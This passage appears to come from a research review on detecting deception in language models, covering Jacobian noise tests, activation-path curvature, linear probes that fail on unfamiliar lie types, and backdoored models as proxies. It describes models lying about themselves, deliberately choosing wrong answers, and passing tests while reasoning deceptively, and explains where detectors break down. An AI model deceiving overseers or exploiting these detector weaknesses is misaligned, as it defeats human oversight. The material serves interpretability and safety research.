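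The noise experiment is closer to a Jacobian measurement, but it mixes two quantities. Let m be the model's preference for its chosen option, measured in log-odds, and J the row of derivatives of that preference with respect to the activations. Small random noise of size s in each activation flips the answer with probability

Φ(−m / (s‖J‖)).

If m = 2 and s‖J‖ = 1, the answer flips 2 percent of the time. Halving the preference m or doubling the Jacobian's norm raises this to 16 percent. Deceptive answers might therefore flip more often only because the model prefers them less strongly. Since J has a single row, one backward pass gives its exact norm, so researchers could distinguish a weaker preference from a larger Jacobian without using random vectors.

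Yuan and colleagues also took the final activations from two responses that led to the same choice, moved gradually from one to the other, and checked whether the model kept making that choice. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 did so along all 192 paths between honest responses but only 161 of 192 between deceptive ones. The deceptive responses were less similar to each other, with a cosine similarity of 0.88 compared with 0.94, so the paths between them were longer and had more chances to cross into the other answer. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3 kept its choice along every path. With strong added noise, it did so along 172 honest and 164 deceptive paths, a difference small enough to be chance.

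The experiment also covers only a narrow kind of deception. The models recommended a deceptive act in an imagined situation, but none was trying to mislead the person asking. People had decided which option counted as deceptive.

### The curvature of an activation path

A second line of work uses the word "curvature" for something else. As a language model processes a token, each layer adds to a running list of activations. Manson (2025), in *Curved Inference*, treats the successive lists as points on a path and measures how sharply the path turns. If v is the path's velocity from layer to layer and a its acceleration, the curvature is

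√(‖v‖²‖a‖² − (v·a)²) / ‖v‖³.

The curvature of the path that activations take through the layers isn't a property of the Jacobian or the Hessian. Suppose each layer doubles every activation. The path is then straight, but three layers make any small disturbance eight times as large. If each layer instead rotates the activations by a fixed angle, the path bends constantly, but disturbances keep their size.

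*Curved Inference II* (Manson, 2025) applies the idea to deception. Manson gave two small models five kinds of prompts, from honest to malicious, and collected 100 responses to each. Three other language models rated how open or evasive each response was, and Manson compared the ratings with a score that adds up the length and curvature of the path.

For the honest prompts on the Gemma model, dropping every response on which the three raters disagreed lowered the p-value for the link between the score and the rated openness from 0.555 to 0.048. The p-value is the chance of a difference at least that large if there were no real link. The curvature was not measured more finely, so this change is not evidence that better measurement reveals a hidden signal. Of the 63 responses left, 60 had the same rating, so the result depends on the other three. Manson also ran dozens of such tests, and about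 one in twenty would fall below 0.05 by chance.

The results for the other model, a version of Llama, were stronger, with many p-values below 0.001. They show that the path score differs between styles of response, but not that it detects deception. Evasive responses had lower scores than explanatory ones, although under the theory deception should make the path more complex. The first study also found that replacing one word in an instruction with a more emotional one changed the path's curvature, so wording alone could produce such differences. Manson acknowledges that the study has no independent evidence of which responses were deceptive.

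### Linear probes on new kinds of lies

A linear probe needs far less compute than any detector based on sampled weights. Training it requires labeled examples, but scoring a response then takes only a dot product with activations the model already computes. Any curvature-based lie detector would have to detect lies better than a linear probe to justify the extra compute.

Linear probes often fail when the lies differ from those in their training data. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, tested this on the 24-billion-parameter model Mistral Small 3.1. One probe reads the activations during the response, and another reads them after a follow-up question that asks whether the response was deceptive. The table gives AUROCs for probes applied two thirds of the way through the model's layers. The last column is for a probe trained on half of the test dataset and scored on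 the other half.

| Kind of lie | Response probe, other training data | Follow-up probe, other training data | Follow-up probe, same dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falsely describing itself, such as as a human | 0.84 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| Denying knowledge of a user's gender | 0.56 | 0.29 | 1.00 |
| Choosing wrong answers to avoid harm | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.82 |
| Denying knowledge of a hazardous subject | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.95 |

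The two follow-up columns use the same activations and differ only in their training data. The information was present in every dataset, but a probe trained on other lies didn't find it. An AUROC of 0.13 is well below chance, which means the probe usually ranked honest responses as more deceptive than lies. Reversing its scores would give 0.87, but a user without labeled lies of the new kind would not know to reverse them.

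A more complex classifier that considers pairs of activations did not solve the problem. It averaged 0.42 across the four datasets and two layers, compared with 0.47 for the ordinary linear probe. Functional attribution needs only trusted examples of normal behavior, so it avoids training on lies, but it is unknown whether it would do better on these datasets.

### How far backdoors can stand in for deception

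A backdoored model resembles a deceptive one in that it behaves well on ordinary tests and differently under conditions the tester doesn't know. A detector that failed on backdoors would therefore be a poor candidate for finding deception.

Success on backdoors is weaker evidence because a backdoor is usually added by training a model to connect a narrow trigger with a particular response, which may create a mechanism unusually separate from the rest of the model. Manson cites Anthropic's warning about its own linear probes, which detected hidden behavior in backdoored models with over 99 percent accuracy. The company's researchers said that the clear signal might result from how they inserted the backdoors and might be absent in models that became deceptive naturally.

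The flat-direction argument has the same weakness, because it applies to behavior that someone adds without disturbing what the model already does. Deception that emerged during ordinary training might develop because it improved the model's scores. It could use the same knowledge of people, planning and language as honest answers. Changing the weights that hold this knowledge would damage normal performance too, so the deceptive behavior would depend on sharp directions, and losses on deceptive examples might rise and fall with losses on trusted inputs.

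The method also needs trusted inputs, which are harder to identify for deception than for backdoors. With a planted backdoor, a tester can get normal examples by leaving out the trigger, but a deceptive model's correct answer doesn't prove that its reasoning was honest, since it might answer correctly to pass a test. Anomalous examples in the trusted set can make detection worse. In one image model, Keenan and colleagues found that when 5 percent of the trusted inputs contained the trigger, the AUROC fell from 0.984 to 0.931 when they averaged over all correlations, and from 0.997 to 0.878 when they compared each input with its best-matching class. If a model were deceptive throughout the trusted set, the method would treat deception as normal and might flag honest answers instead.
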